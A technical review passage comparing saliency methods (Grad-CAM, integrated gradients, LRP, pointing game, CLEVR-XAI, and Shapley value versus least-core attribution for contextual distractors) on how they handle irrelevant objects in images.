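Most published comparisons between Grad-CAM and pixel-level methods are unfair because the methods are normally applied at different layers. Any network can be split into an early part, which turns the image into feature maps, and a late part, which turns the feature maps into a logit. Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the late part, while integrated gradients at the pixels has to explain both. By the last convolutional layer, the network has already turned edges and colours into features such as "dog's head" in a particular cell, which makes it much easier to put the attribution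 in the right quarter of the grid. If Grad-CAM scores higher than integrated gradients, the choice of layer may be the reason, rather than the method itself.

Rao and colleagues applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and enlarged all maps to the size of the image. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input (here, gradient times activation) localised about as well as Grad-CAM.

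For ResNet152, this result follows from the mathematics. Only an average over positions and one linear layer come after its last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline reduces to gradient times activation, which means all three methods compute the same products. The agreement on VGG19 is more informative because several non-linear layers follow its convolutions.

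The plain gradient and guided backpropagation improve less when computed at a later layer. In networks that average over positions, every cell at the last layer gets the same gradient, so both methods score exactly 0.25 there. On VGG19, their maps at the last layer were noisy and only slightly concentrated on the target. Neither method multiplies by the activations, which contain most of the information about where the dog is.

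Across seven networks, integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily from the first layer to the last, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM stayed poor until shortly before the last layer. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer is therefore not a reliable way to get a finer map. But a map from a late layer explains only the small part of the network after that layer, and a cell over a bicycle may be active because of a dog beside it.

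### Smoothing

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring the pixel maps with a Gaussian kernel improved them. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the input with a kernel 257 pixels wide scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though integrated gradients explained the whole network. Smoothing also made the two methods succeed and fail on the same grids more often, and the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.3 to 0.78.

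The two-pixel object from the theory section, with its attributions of +2 and −2, may explain why this works. Blurring the signed map adds neighbouring values together before the negative ones are dropped, so such pairs cancel, leaving roughly the net contribution of each region. When Rao and colleagues blurred gradient times input on VGG19 and displayed both signs, positive attribution was concentrated in the target picture and negative attribution in the others. In one grid with a dog and a wolf, the raw map was bright on both animals, but after blurring only the dog was positive.

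On ResNet18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues explain this by batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that shifts activations so that they centre on zero. A weakly present feature may then have a negative activation, and the sign of its contribution no longer shows whether it counts for or against the class. Part of the evidence is also in constants that gradient times input leaves out. They tested this explanation on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, where blurring also did not systematically improve gradient times input. Integrated gradients may avoid the problem because its attributions always add up to the change in the score from the baseline.

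A kernel of 257 pixels is wider than each 224-pixel picture in the grid. A map smoothed with it can show which quarter of the grid matters, but it would blur together a dog and the bicycle it leans against in a photograph. The high scores apply to large objects that are far apart.

### LRP and its settings

LRP scored high at all three layers, including the pixels. Rao and colleagues mainly used a configuration that applies the $z^+$ rule, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions, in nearly all convolutional layers. They then tested a rule with a parameter $\gamma$, which gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps the negative ones. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1 when $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the positive contribution counts as 3.75, and they receive about 2.73 and −0.73.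 As $\gamma$ grows, these values approach 2 and 0, the same as under the $z^+$ rule.

LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ up to 0.01, especially at the pixels, and localised well with $\gamma$ from 0.1 upwards. Depending on $\gamma$, LRP can therefore be among the worst or the best methods on the same network and images.

The good settings may do well mainly because the basic rule already localises well at the last layer, with the convolutional layers contributing little. If relevance flows only along positive contributions, each cell's relevance keeps its sign from the last layer to the pixels, so the pixel map keeps the last layer's division into quarters. Rao and colleagues point out that such a map leaves out the negative contributions in the layers between, which are part of the network's computation. GridPG doesn't penalise this omission because it counts only positive attribution.

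A low GridPG score also doesn't prove that the saliency map is wrong. In the lowest-scoring grids, Rao and colleagues found that gradient times input and last-layer Grad-CAM had often highlighted something in another picture that fitted the target class, which the network may well have used. Covering the other picture and checking whether the logit falls would help decide such cases.

### Rendered scenes in which a question picks the target

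In a grid, the target is a whole photograph. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tested maps on scenes with smaller objects, often close together and sometimes partly hidden. CLEVR consists of computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface, with questions about each image. A network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and chooses one of 28 answers. The question determines which object matters, so the correct map for one image changes from question to question.

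The test set has 10,000 new images with 3 to 10 objects each, and the rendering program records which pixels belong to which object. Arras and colleagues wrote 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones about several objects. They trained a Relation Network, which answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly, and they explained only its correct answers.

Subtracting the reported share of attribution on the target from the reported share on all objects gives the share on objects the question is not about. The table shows the averages for simple questions.

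| Method | Target | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| Excitation backprop | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| SmoothGrad | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Gradient | 49% | 17% | 34% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| DeconvNet | 18% | 11% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 23% | 68% |

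The share of attribution on the target is, by itself, a misleading measure of how these methods treat irrelevant objects. Integrated gradients ranked third by this measure but put more attribution on the other objects than any other method. The plain gradient scored much lower on the target, mainly because a third of its attribution fell on the empty background. This makes its map look noisy, whereas the integrated gradients map may lead a viewer to think a second object matters.

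Grad-CAM did badly in both respects. Less than a third of the attribution it placed on objects was on the target. The network's design probably explains much of this. Its convolutional layers process the image without the question, so the feature maps respond to every object in the scene. The network selects the tiny cyan sphere only in later layers, which combine the cells with the question. The gradients at the individual cells reflect this selection, but Grad-CAM averages them over the whole feature map. Arras and colleagues also attribute the failure to this averaging. The same problem occurs in the two-cell example, but here nobody altered the network to produce it. They did not test HiResCAM, which would have shown how much of the failure comes from averaging and how much from the coarse grid.

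The percentages are higher than a user would get, because Arras and colleagues tried many variants of each method and reported the one that did best on this benchmark. Integrated gradients put 71 per cent of its attribution on the target when the baseline was the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the surface, but only 27 per cent with the usual black baseline. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 10 percentage points lower with the amount of noise its inventors recommend.

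For most methods they also squared the attributions before computing the shares. If every pixel of the target has an attribution of 3 and every pixel of an equally large neighbour has 1, the target's share is 75 per cent, but after squaring it is 90 per cent. They did not square Grad-CAM's map, which needed no such processing, so the comparison puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Their other measure takes the n brightest pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the target, and reports the percentage that lie on the target. It avoids this problem because squaring does not change which pixels are brightest. LRP scored 72 per cent on it, integrated gradients 53 and the gradient 34, while Grad-CAM was still last with 17. For half of the questions, at most 1 per cent of Grad-CAM's brightest pixels were on the target.

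### Whether the other objects were irrelevant

The network has to find the tiny cyan sphere to name the sphere's material. A tiny cyan cube nearby could make this harder, and if the cube were also a sphere, the question would be ambiguous. Some attribution on the cube may therefore be correct.

The complex questions support this for integrated gradients. For example, a question might ask for the colour of the cube to the left of the brown sphere. It uniquely identifies the sphere and the cube, but a program that answers it step by step also processes every other object to the left of the sphere. Integrated gradients put 67 per cent of its attribution on the uniquely identified objects and 87 per cent on all objects processed at any step. A larger region always gets a larger share, but for guided backpropagation the share rose only from 65 to 71 per cent. So a good part of the attribution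 that integrated gradients places on "other" objects falls on objects that the question involves.

Arras and colleagues tried to check their assumption with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The shares hardly changed, with LRP rising from 85 to 87 per cent and integrated gradients falling from 71 to 70 per cent. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the target whatever the question, but they base this conclusion on the maps they were testing. Rendering the scene again without one of the other objects and comparing the answer scores would provide independent evidence.

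The results also seem to contradict Sixt and colleagues, who proved that maps from the $z^+$ rule become insensitive to the class. The best LRP variant here used that rule in every hidden layer. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may appear only in networks much deeper than their 12 layers. Another possible explanation is that Sixt and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the class to explain, which leaves all activations as they were. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question is a new input that changes the activations in the later layers, so the map can move to another object even if it would look the same for the answers "metal" and "rubber" to the same question. A high score on CLEVR-XAI doesn't show that a method can separate the "dog" map from the "bicycle" map of one photograph.

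Finally, the methods did better on larger targets. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions whose target covered at least 1,000 pixels, the gradient's share on the target rose from 49 to 82 per cent, Grad-CAM's from 9 to 29 and LRP's from 85 to 91. These targets are also less often hidden behind something, so size is not the only difference. Arras and colleagues did not report results by the number of objects in the scene.

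### Photographs and the difficult subset

The figures most often cited for cluttered photographs come from the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues reported each method's accuracy on all test images and on a difficult subset, where the target fills less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) repeated the test with newer methods. Its own method, extremal perturbations, searches for the region of a fixed area that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred.

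The first table gives results for PASCAL VOC 2007 and the second for COCO. In both, the GoogleNet column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the other two from Fong and colleagues. Each entry shows the accuracy in per cent on all images, the accuracy on the difficult subset and the drop in percentage points.

| PASCAL VOC 2007 | GoogleNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 → 42.6 (26.9) | 69.6 → 42.4 (27.2) | 69.6 → 42.4 (27.2) |
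| DeconvNet | 74.3 → 49.4 (24.9) | 67.5 → 44.2 (23.3) | 68.6 → 44.7 (23.9) |
| LRP | 72.8 → 50.2 (22.6) | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | – | 75.9 → 53.0 (22.9) | 77.2 → 59.4 (17.8) |
| Gradient | 79.3 → 61.4 (17.9) | 76.3 → 56.9 (19.4) | 72.3 → 56.8 (15.5) |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 → 60.4 (18.9) | 77.1 → 56.6 (20.5) | 84.4 → 70.8 (13.6) |
| CAM | 80.8 → 61.9 (18.9) | – | – |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 → 72.3 (12.8) | 79.9 → 66.5 (13.4) | 90.7 → 82.1 (8.6) |
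| Grad-CAM | – | 86.6 → 74.0 (12.6) | 90.4 → 82.3 (8.1) |
| RISE | – | 86.9 → 75.1 (11.8) | 86.4 → 78.8 (7.6) |
| Extremal perturbations | – | 88.0 → 76.1 (11.9) | 88.9 → 78.7 (10.2) |

| COCO | GoogleNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 27.7 → 19.4 (8.3) | 27.8 → 19.5 (8.3) | 27.8 → 19.5 (8.3) |
| DeconvNet | 35.7 → 27.9 (7.8) | 30.7 → 23.0 (7.7) | 30.0 → 21.9 (8.1) |
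| LRP | 40.2 → 32.7 (7.5) | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | – | 39.1 → 31.4 (7.7) | 42.1 → 35.3 (6.8) |
| Gradient | 42.6 → 36.3 (6.3) | 37.7 → 31.4 (6.3) | 35.0 → 29.4 (5.6) |
| Excitation backprop | 43.6 → 37.1 (6.5) | 39.8 → 32.8 (7.0) | 49.6 → 43.9 (5.7) |
| CAM | 41.6 → 35.0 (6.6) | – | – |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 53.8 → 48.3 (5.5) | 49.7 → 44.3 (5.4) | 58.5 → 53.6 (4.9) |
| Grad-CAM | – | 54.2 → 49.0 (5.2) | 57.3 → 52.3 (5.0) |
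| RISE | – | 50.8 → 45.3 (5.5) | 54.7 → 50.0 (4.7) |
| Extremal perturbations | – | 51.5 → 45.9 (5.6) | 56.5 → 51.5 (5.0) |

Every method is less accurate on the difficult subset than on the full set. On VOC, for instance, excitation backprop on VGG16 falls from 77.1 to 56.6 per cent. The full set includes the difficult images, so the gap between them and the other images is larger than the table shows. The drops are smaller on COCO, probably because most of its images are crowded enough to count as difficult.

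The 20.5-point drop can't be attributed to irrelevant objects alone, because the subset also changes the size of the target. A randomly chosen point has a 40 per cent chance of hitting a dog that fills 40 per cent of the image, but only a 10 per cent chance if the dog fills 10 per cent, whether or not there is a bicycle in the picture. Small targets are also harder for coarse maps to locate. CAM's grid in this test had only 7 cells along the shorter side of a 224-pixel image, so each cell was 32 pixels wide.

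The first row of each table shows a rule that always points at the centre of the image, so other objects can't affect it. On VOC it still loses about 27 points on the subset, more than any saliency method. The subset would therefore lower scores considerably even if other objects had no effect on the maps. Subtracting the 27 points from the other rows would not isolate the effect of clutter, because a good map's score depends less on where the target is than the rule's score does.

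A miss in the pointing game also does not show where the peak was. It could be on the bicycle, on the grass or just outside the dog's outline. Both collections have annotations for the other classes, so one could count how many misses land on another object. Splitting the images into four groups, by whether the target is small or large and whether other objects are present, would also show more than the single subset does.

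### Better evidence for an effect of other objects

Zhang and colleagues compared two methods on the same images, which holds target size constant. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, excitation backprop's map for "elephant" was also bright on the zebra. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not elephant", which removes most of the brightness on the zebra. On the difficult VOC images with GoogleNet, this raised accuracy from 60.4 to 72.3 per cent. The same kind of subtraction improved DeconvNet even more, from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. It made no difference for CAM, because CAM's map for "not elephant" is the negative of its map for "elephant", so subtracting it leaves the peak in the same place.

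The targets are equally small before and after the subtraction, so size cannot explain the gain. Much of the gain must come from removing attribution that the two maps share, including attribution to other objects. The gain was also about twice as large on the difficult subset (11.9 points) as on all images (5.8 points). But the shared attribution may include background, and subtraction tends to concentrate the map on the most distinctive part of the target, which helps in a game where only the map's peak counts. The 11.9 points are therefore only a rough indication of the effect of other objects.

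The cleanest design would keep the same target in the same place and add irrelevant objects one at a time. Kim and colleagues came close to this with white boxes and letters, and found that attribution moved from the box to the letter when a letter appeared. The CLEVR rendering program could produce such images with realistic lighting. Photographs are harder to edit this way, because a pasted object, such as a bicycle, may hide part of the scene or look out of place.

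The pointing game's rankings also depend on the layer at which each map is computed. Zhang and colleagues computed excitation backprop maps at an intermediate layer, which they had chosen using separate images, and gradient maps at the pixels. When they computed the gradient and DeconvNet maps at GoogleNet's last convolutional layer instead, the maps became meaningless, which agrees with the results on grids. Contrastive excitation backprop lost only a little accuracy at that layer.

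Grad-CAM was last on CLEVR-XAI but near the top of both tables here. On ResNet-50, its averaging does no harm at the last layer, and the pointing game is an easier test because it uses only the map's peak. Fong and colleagues also helped their own method by choosing smaller regions for COCO because its objects are smaller. A user with a single photograph usually either doesn't know the target's size or already knows where it is.

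### A fixed central map on video

Recent work on video confirms how much the position of the target matters. *READ* tests saliency methods on VideoMamba, a network that reads a video as one long sequence of image patches. The test uses 300 clips of people handling things, in which other researchers had drawn boxes around the hands and objects. A fixed map that marks the centre of every frame had its peak inside a box in 70 per cent of the frames, the same score as integrated gradients and slightly higher than Layer-CAM's 66 per cent. Only READ (81 per cent) and a version of LRP (90 per cent), both designed for this type of network, did clearly better.

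Even a random map scored 44 per cent, so the boxes must cover a large part of the frame. The overlap measure (IoU) did not separate the methods any better. With the brightest quarter of each map as the region, the central map scored 0.32, against 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.35 for the best method.

Integrated gradients contained more information about the model than a dot in the middle of the image, but the pointing game failed to detect it. The study also restored and removed patches in the order of their attribution and measured the effect on the class score. On the same collection, the gap between the restoration and removal curves was 0.205 for integrated gradients and 0.101 for the central dot.

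Cameras usually point at the action, so the centre of the image is a good guess for its location. The middle frame was a poor guess when the task was to find the annotated step within a longer video. Always choosing it was right in 7 per cent of the clips, while a random choice was right in about half. A control that always chooses the centre is therefore useful wherever objects tend to be in the middle, and a method that cannot beat it has not shown that it can find the target among other objects.

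### Vision transformers and CLIP

Nearly all results on images come from convolutional networks, but Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues also tested transformers in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They compared 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their CLIP model uses the same type of transformer, so differences between it and the vision transformer mainly reflect training. They ranked the methods on six measures and averaged each method's ranks, so scores can range from 1 (best) to 11 (worst).

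On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM did well on the ResNet-50, with an average rank of 2.67. On the transformer, it tied at 3.33 with a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, although Grad-CAM's maps changed far more when the image changed slightly. On ten collections of medical images, the ranking of methods depended much more on the network. SmoothGrad ranked best for eye scans on the ResNet-50 but last overall on the transformer. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 7.78 for CT scans on the ResNet-50 but ranked best for the same scans on the transformer. Occlusion ranked best overall on CLIP.

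These rankings don't show which method puts the least attribution on irrelevant objects. Kowsar and colleagues measure what they call localisation without using object outlines. They blur the image, restore the regions with the highest attribution and record how quickly the model recovers its prediction. A map that highlights a bicycle therefore scores well if the bicycle helps the model recover its prediction. The averages also combine faithfulness with stability, and the two often disagree. The study is still a good reason not to choose a method for a transformer based on good results with VGG16 or ResNet-50.

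There are now versions of LRP designed for transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a game in which players move backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels, and a patch's attribution depends on how much of the play reaches it. One of the resulting methods localised better on the transformer ViT-B/16 than every method it was compared with, including some made for transformers. With settings selected for localisation, it scored 0.711, which fell to 0.624 when the attention blocks used ordinary gradients instead of the new rule.

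The game has a temperature $\tau$ that shows how a map can localise better without any change in the network. If two inputs make positive contributions $c_1$ and $c_2$ to a unit, the first receives the share

$$\frac{c_1^{1/\tau}}{c_1^{1/\tau} + c_2^{1/\tau}}.$$

With contributions of 3 from the dog and 1 from the bicycle, the dog receives 75 per cent at $\tau = 1$, where the method is equivalent to a standard form of LRP. At $\tau = 0.5$ it receives 90 per cent. The bicycle then looks less important, although the network's use of it has not changed. If the contributions were reversed, lowering the temperature $\tau$ would reduce the dog's share instead. The paper treats values of $\tau$ other than 1 as deliberate distortions for examining the network.

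The method also holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the given image, so its maps cannot show when a bicycle lowers the "dog" logit by drawing attention away from the dog.

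## Objects that help in part of an image and hurt in the whole

A bicycle may raise the dog logit when only a corner of the dog is visible and lower it when the whole dog is in view. A saliency map gives each region only one score, which depends on how the method combines these opposite effects. Nagarajan and colleagues, who introduced the term contextual distractor, compared two game-theoretic ways of combining them. The Shapley value averages an object's effects over many partly hidden versions of the image. The least core assigns scores so that no group of patches has a total score much lower than the logit it produces on its own.

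Unlike the optimised patches in BAM, a contextual distractor changes the logit. It may also be correlated with the label, unlike a suppressor variable. The dispute is therefore about how much credit it should get, and whether that credit should be positive or negative.

### The Shapley value of a region

Both methods divide the image into a set $N$ of patches. For any set $S$ of patches, $v(S)$ is the target logit when only those patches are visible and a fixed colour covers the rest. The Shapley value of a patch is the average change in the logit when that patch appears, taken over all possible orders of revealing the patches one at a time.

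The same works for a whole region $D$, such as the bicycle, if it counts as a single patch. Let $m$ be the number of other patches and $r_j$ the average effect of $D$ on the logit when $j$ of them are visible. In a random order, $D$ is equally likely to appear at any position, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_D = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m} r_j .$$

Suppose the image consists of a bicycle and three dog patches, and the dog logit depends only on the number of visible dog patches and whether the bicycle is visible.

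| Visible dog patches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the bicycle | −2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Logit with the bicycle | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Effect of the bicycle | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In the full photograph, the bicycle lowers the "dog" logit from 8 to 7, which makes it a contextual distractor for $\gamma = 1$. But its Shapley value is (2 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = +0.5, so a Shapley map shows it as weak support for "dog".

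A correctly calculated Shapley score can differ in sign from the patch's effect in the full photograph. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) lists the four properties that only the Shapley value has together: the scores add up to the total, a patch that never changes the logit gets 0, patches with identical effects get identical scores, and the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of the separate scores. The last property is useful for images because subtracting the "bicycle" map from the "dog" map gives the correct Shapley map for the difference between the two logits. None of the four properties requires a score to have the same sign as the effect in the full photograph.

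### The least core

The least core starts from a different requirement. The scores $x$ must add up to the logit of the full image, and every set of patches should get a total of at least the logit it reaches alone. Usually no scores satisfy all of these conditions, so the method allows every set the same shortfall $\varepsilon$ and makes it as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(N) = v(N), \quad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N,$$

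where $x(S)$ is the sum of the scores in $S$. The least core is the set of all scores that work with the smallest possible shortfall, $\varepsilon^*$, which is also called the slack.

In the example, the scores must add up to 7, but the three dog patches alone reach 8 and the bicycle alone reaches 0. With a slack of 0.5, the dog patches' scores must total at least 7.5 and the bicycle's score must be at least −0.5. These minimums add up to exactly 7, so a smaller slack would push their sum above 7. The bicycle therefore gets −0.5, whereas its Shapley value is +0.5. Giving each dog patch 2.5 satisfies the remaining conditions.

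### When the two methods must disagree

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on this gap. They assume that the region's average effect never increases as more of the image becomes visible, $r_0 \ge r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_m$, and call this average marginal monotonicity. By their theorem, the Shapley value of a contextual distractor $D$ exceeds its score $x(D)$ in any least-core solution by at least

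$$\frac{(r_0 - r_m) + (r_1 - r_m) + \dots + (r_{m-1} - r_m)}{m+1} \;-\; \varepsilon^* .$$

The example yields (3 + 2 + 1)/4 − 0.5 = 1, which is exactly the difference between +0.5 and −0.5.

The proof uses only one of the least core's conditions. Let $C$ be everything in the image except $D$. The patches in $C$ must get at least $v(C) - \varepsilon^*$, which leaves at most $v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon^*$ for $D$. Since $v(N) - v(C)$ is $r_m$, the effect of $D$ in the full image, $x(D) \le r_m + \varepsilon^*$. The Shapley value is the average of all the $r_j$, and subtracting $x(D)$ from it gives the bound. This step doesn't need monotonicity, but monotonicity ensures that none of the terms $r_j - r_m$ is negative.

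A positive gap is guaranteed only if the slack is small enough, and the slack depends on the logit of the blank image, which has little to do with the bicycle. In the table, the blank image's logit is −2. Suppose we add 2 to every logit, so that it becomes 0. The bicycle's effects and its Shapley value stay the same, but the dog patches alone now reach 10, the bicycle alone reaches 2, and the scores must add up to 9. The slack rises to 1.5, and the least core gives the bicycle +0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

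By the same reasoning, when the blank-image logit is 0, the slack is at least half of the fall from $r_0$ to $r_m$. If the effect falls in equal steps, the average in the theorem is also half of that fall, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gap. It can guarantee one only if the effect stays high for most of the steps and drops late. This matters for the study of photographs by Nagarajan and colleagues, who subtracted the blank-image logit.

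*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with such a late drop. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14. Two distractors add 5 each, but their presence removes a bonus of 60 that the four useful players earn together. Together, the distractors add 10 until all four useful players are present, and then subtract 50. The slack is 30, and the least core gives the pair −20.

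The two distractors have a Shapley value of (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2 when treated as one region, but +3 each, or +6 together, when treated as two separate players. The total is higher because the second distractor does no further damage once the first has removed the bonus. Cutting an object into patches can therefore turn a negative Shapley value into a positive one. The theorem treats the object as one region, but an ordinary Shapley map scores the patches separately.

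The theorem also covers other weighted averages of the $r_j$, called semivalues. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that if a region's effect is monotone, moving weight towards images with more visible patches can only lower its score. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the bicycle's score falls from +0.5 to 0. With all the weight on the full photograph, it is −1, the same value occlusion would give if it covered exactly the bicycle. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against this extreme because the score would not show that the bicycle supports "dog" when the dog is mostly covered.

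### A red marker on dogs and some cats

To test the theory, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog image, to 30 per cent of the cat images and to none of the bird images, so the marker mainly indicated dogs. They then examined how it affected the cat logit.

They divided each image into 64 patches and sampled 2,000 sets of patches outside the marker. For each network, they kept 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker, on average, raised the cat logit in the fifth of these sets with the lowest cat logits and lowered it in the fifth with the highest. The average effects were +0.351 and −0.373 on the ResNet-50, and +0.917 and −1.331 on the transformer. No bird had a marker, so the marker may have raised both the cat and the dog logit, and the dog logit by more.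 The increase therefore does not mean that the networks used the marker as evidence for cats over dogs.

The table shows the average score of a marker patch over the images that had patches at least 40 per cent covered by the marker, 74 for the ResNet-50 and 80 for the transformer. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue computed by showing each of the other patches with a probability of one half.

| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
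|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

The transformer's results fit the theory well. On the ResNet-50, the least core still gives the marker slightly positive credit, and the Banzhaf value is almost as low. The sampled sets used for the least core also showed about half of the patches, while the Shapley value weights nearly empty images as heavily as half-visible ones. Much of the difference between 0.220 and 0.041 may therefore come from which partly hidden images each method used, and less from averaging itself.

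A second test supports this reading. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the whole marker as one region and varied the probability of showing each of the other patches from 20 to 80 per cent. As that probability rose, the marker's score fell from 0.457 above its least-core score to 0.145 below it on the ResNet-50, and from 1.742 above to 0.093 below on the transformer. Averaging over images with most patches visible can thus give a contextual distractor an even lower score than the least core does. The Shapley value of the whole marker was still higher than its least-core score, by 0.138 on the ResNet-50 and 0.703 on the transformer, so cutting the marker into patches cannot explain the entire gap.

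### Fire on stoves and flags on poles

For natural photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues needed objects that affect a classifier but aren't part of the target object. They took them from *Salient ImageNet*, a collection by Singla and Feizi (2021). Singla and Feizi call a visual feature *core* if it is always part of the object and *spurious* if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid".

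Singla and Feizi found these features by looking at individual units near the output of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the class. They showed five crowd workers the images that activated each unit most strongly, along with heatmaps, and the workers judged whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious. Singla and Feizi then used the units' activation maps as rough masks for 65 images per feature.

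Nagarajan and colleagues checked the masks with two other models, one that finds objects from a text description and one that outlines them. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and measured the region's effect on the target logit in many partly hidden versions of the photograph. They kept a region only if the network classified the photograph correctly and the region's average effect was negative in the 30 per cent of versions with the highest target logits and positive in the rest. The effect also had to have the expected sign in at least 60 per cent of each group. This left 354 regions for the ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16.

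The controls were 200 randomly placed regions per network that also affected the logit but did not change sign in this way. The table gives the average total score of all patches in a region.

| Network | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Contextual distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Random controls | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contextual distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
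| ViT-B/16 | Random controls | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The difference has the predicted direction on both networks, and the controls rule out the possibility that the Shapley value simply gives more credit to every influential region. But the least core reduces the distractors' credit by only 46 per cent on the ResNet-50 and 24 per cent on the transformer. Its scores for them are still clearly positive on average, so a reader of a least-core map would usually still see these regions highlighted as support for the class.

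In two photographs, an object got positive saliency scores even though adding it to a large part of the image lowered the class logit. In a picture of a stove with a fire, adding the fire to one large set of other patches lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's score was 3.60 with Shapley values and 0.85 with the least core. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the US flag to a similar set of patches lowered the "flagpole" logit from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's score was 3.76 with Shapley values and 1.77 with the least core.

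The study contains little about other saliency methods. Nagarajan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, the Shapley value and the least core on 100 ImageNet images, but only by the largest shortfall of any sampled set of patches. This was 0.58 for the least core and 0.69 to 0.70 for the others, as expected, since the least core is designed to minimise it. The comparison doesn't show how much attribution Grad-CAM would put on the fire or the flag.

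### How far the selected regions support the claim

The study can't show how common contextual distractors are, because Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions whose effect changed sign. Singla and Feizi's 65 images for each of 160 spurious features give about 10,400 combinations. The 354 that were kept don't give a reliable rate, because Nagarajan and colleagues presumably excluded some of the others for different reasons, such as a wrong prediction or a mask that was too large. They say their results describe the selected regions and not ImageNet in general.

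The selection also makes positive Shapley values likely. They chose regions by sampling contexts with the same weights that the Shapley value uses for a whole region, so a selected region's Shapley value is roughly 0.7 times a positive number plus 0.3 times a negative one. If the two effects are equally strong, say +2 and −2, the value is +0.8. The comparison with the least core is more informative because the least-core scores were not used to select regions.

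The selection used contexts with high logits, but a contextual distractor is defined by its effect in the complete image. An object that lowers the logit in most of the high-scoring contexts probably lowers it in the full photograph too, but it may not always do so. The logits for the stove and the flagpole also come from partly hidden images. Checking whether a region meets the definition would require only two more logits, those of the full photograph with and without the object.

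Images in which little is visible are also unlike anything in the networks' training data. If a flag on an otherwise blank background raises the "flagpole" logit by several units, the increase may reflect how the network handles unusual inputs more than how it handles photographs. Both methods depend on such images to some extent, but the Shapley value depends on them more because it gives equal weight to every number of visible patches.

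### Whether the flag deserves credit

Fire and flags are more relevant to an image's label than a random bicycle is. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected photographs that show a US flag but no pole, and ImageNet classifiers labelled them "flagpole". The collection shows that a flag alone can be enough for this label, but not how often the mistake happens, because the researchers selected the photographs partly by these predictions. Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet reduced reliance on spurious features overall, but "flagpole" remained one of the strongly affected classes.

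The flag's Shapley score of 3.76 is therefore useful to a user who wants to know whether the classifier relies on flags, and a map that gave the flag less credit would make this shortcut harder to find. A user who wants to know what the flag does in this particular photograph needs a negative score, since the pole may already be sufficient and the flag may only lower the classifier's score. The Shapley value and the least core both give the flag a positive score instead.

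A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant to average over contexts. Kera and colleagues concede that averaging is natural if one wants to know the average contribution. On this view, the +0.5 for the bicycle is correct, but it is a mistake to read it as the bicycle's effect in the full photograph. Nagarajan and colleagues seem to have moved toward this view. In an earlier workshop version, they wrote that the least core gives distractors "more appropriate attribution", while in the October version they recommend it as a complement to the Shapley value.

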